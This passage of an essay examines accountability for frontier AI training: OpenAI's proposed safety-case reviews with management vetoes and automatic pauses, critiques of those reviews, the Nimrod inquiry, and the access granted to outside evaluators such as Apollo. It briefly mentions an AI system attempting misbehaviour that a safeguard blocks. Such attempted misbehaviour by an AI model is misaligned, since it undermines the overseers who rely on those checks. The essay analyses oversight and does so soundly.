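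The scheme includes duties for people. According to *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, on the Chinese technology site IT之家, several senior managers, including the heads of research and safety and the chief scientist, would review each safety case, and any of them could veto the run. The managers in charge of a run would answer for its safety case and for the response to any incident, and this would count in their performance reviews. If nobody acknowledged a serious alert in time, the run would pause automatically, whereas the Patriot system fired when its operators did nothing.

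The independent blogger thezvi writes in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned* that the plan would be far better than present practice if OpenAI fully carried it out, but he doubts it would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system. He would also give vetoes to the board and technical staff, so that the power is not confined to one level of management. He would count attempted misbehaviour as an incident even if a safeguard stopped it. Leveson's model supports counting blocked attempts, because they give the company feedback it would otherwise discard. Before OpenAI's proposal, Feakins and colleagues had found significant limitations in earlier work on safety cases for AI alignment.

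The quality of a safety case depends on the people who challenge it. In 2006 a British Nimrod patrol aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and exploded, killing all 14 people aboard. The aircraft had a safety case, but Charles Haddon-Cave, the barrister who led the inquiry, found that the people who prepared and approved it had assumed the aircraft was "safe anyway" after some 30 years of flying, and had treated the work as a paper exercise. He traced the failure through two companies and the Ministry of Defence and still criticised individuals by name, so studying the whole arrangement doesn't have to mean excusing everyone in it.

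Everyone with a veto at OpenAI would be an OpenAI employee. Engadget's *Former OpenAI employee says AI should be regulated like nuclear power plants* reports that David Robinson, who had led the writing of the company's published safety reports, left and called its culture "broken". He wants AI to have the layers of redundancy and slow planning of a nuclear plant or a busy airport. If the managers with vetoes are all under pressure to launch the next model, their approvals are no more independent than the checks of two tired sailors on the same bearing.

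By November OpenAI had added further reviews. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes a safety review before a model moves from research to use by employees, and another before its release to customers. An internal advisory group may review these decisions, and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board oversees them. OpenAI also signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, four outside organisations whose staff would examine its work from inside the company. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* lists what they can have access to, including training data, source code and discussions with researchers.

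Outside assessors, the natural answer to the charge that institutions approve themselves, still depend on what the institution lets them see and publish. thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* describes the terms under which Apollo assesses OpenAI. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, but not just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI confirms it or Apollo verifies it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so.

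OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised in September that assessors would have "employee-like access". Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of a safety research group, objecting that only two of the four organisations seem able to talk to staff and that none can read the internal messaging system. OpenAI replied that no standards for such assessments exist yet, that it expects to deepen the arrangement, and that assessors can ask to speak to employees not on the approved list.

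It is too early to know whether any of this prevents incidents. One early test will be whether the assessors publish a finding that OpenAI would have preferred to keep private, and whether OpenAI changes a training run because of it.

### Whether the system has to be an agent

None of these schemes depends on the claim that the reviewer and her program think or act as one. Leveson's model requires controllers, feedback and something to control, all of which a central heating system has. An engineer can write a safety case for a bridge, which neither thinks nor acts. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven come closest to needing the claim, because they borrowed the idea of responding to reasons from a theory about persons. But a machine can respond to people's reasons because people built it to, as lift doors do, and under the tracing condition the inspector then looks to a human being for an explanation.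 Giere, who restricts agency to people, could accept all of these schemes.

Some of the duties fall on organisations. Green puts the burden of proof on a public agency, and the European court put obligations on SCHUFA. The law can do this because it treats such bodies as legal persons, as it did long before List and Pettit wrote about group agents. Their theory becomes relevant if someone claims that the agency deserves moral blame for what happened to the fruit picker, as well as owing her the money. Even then, the blame would fall on the agency as an organisation, with or without the program.
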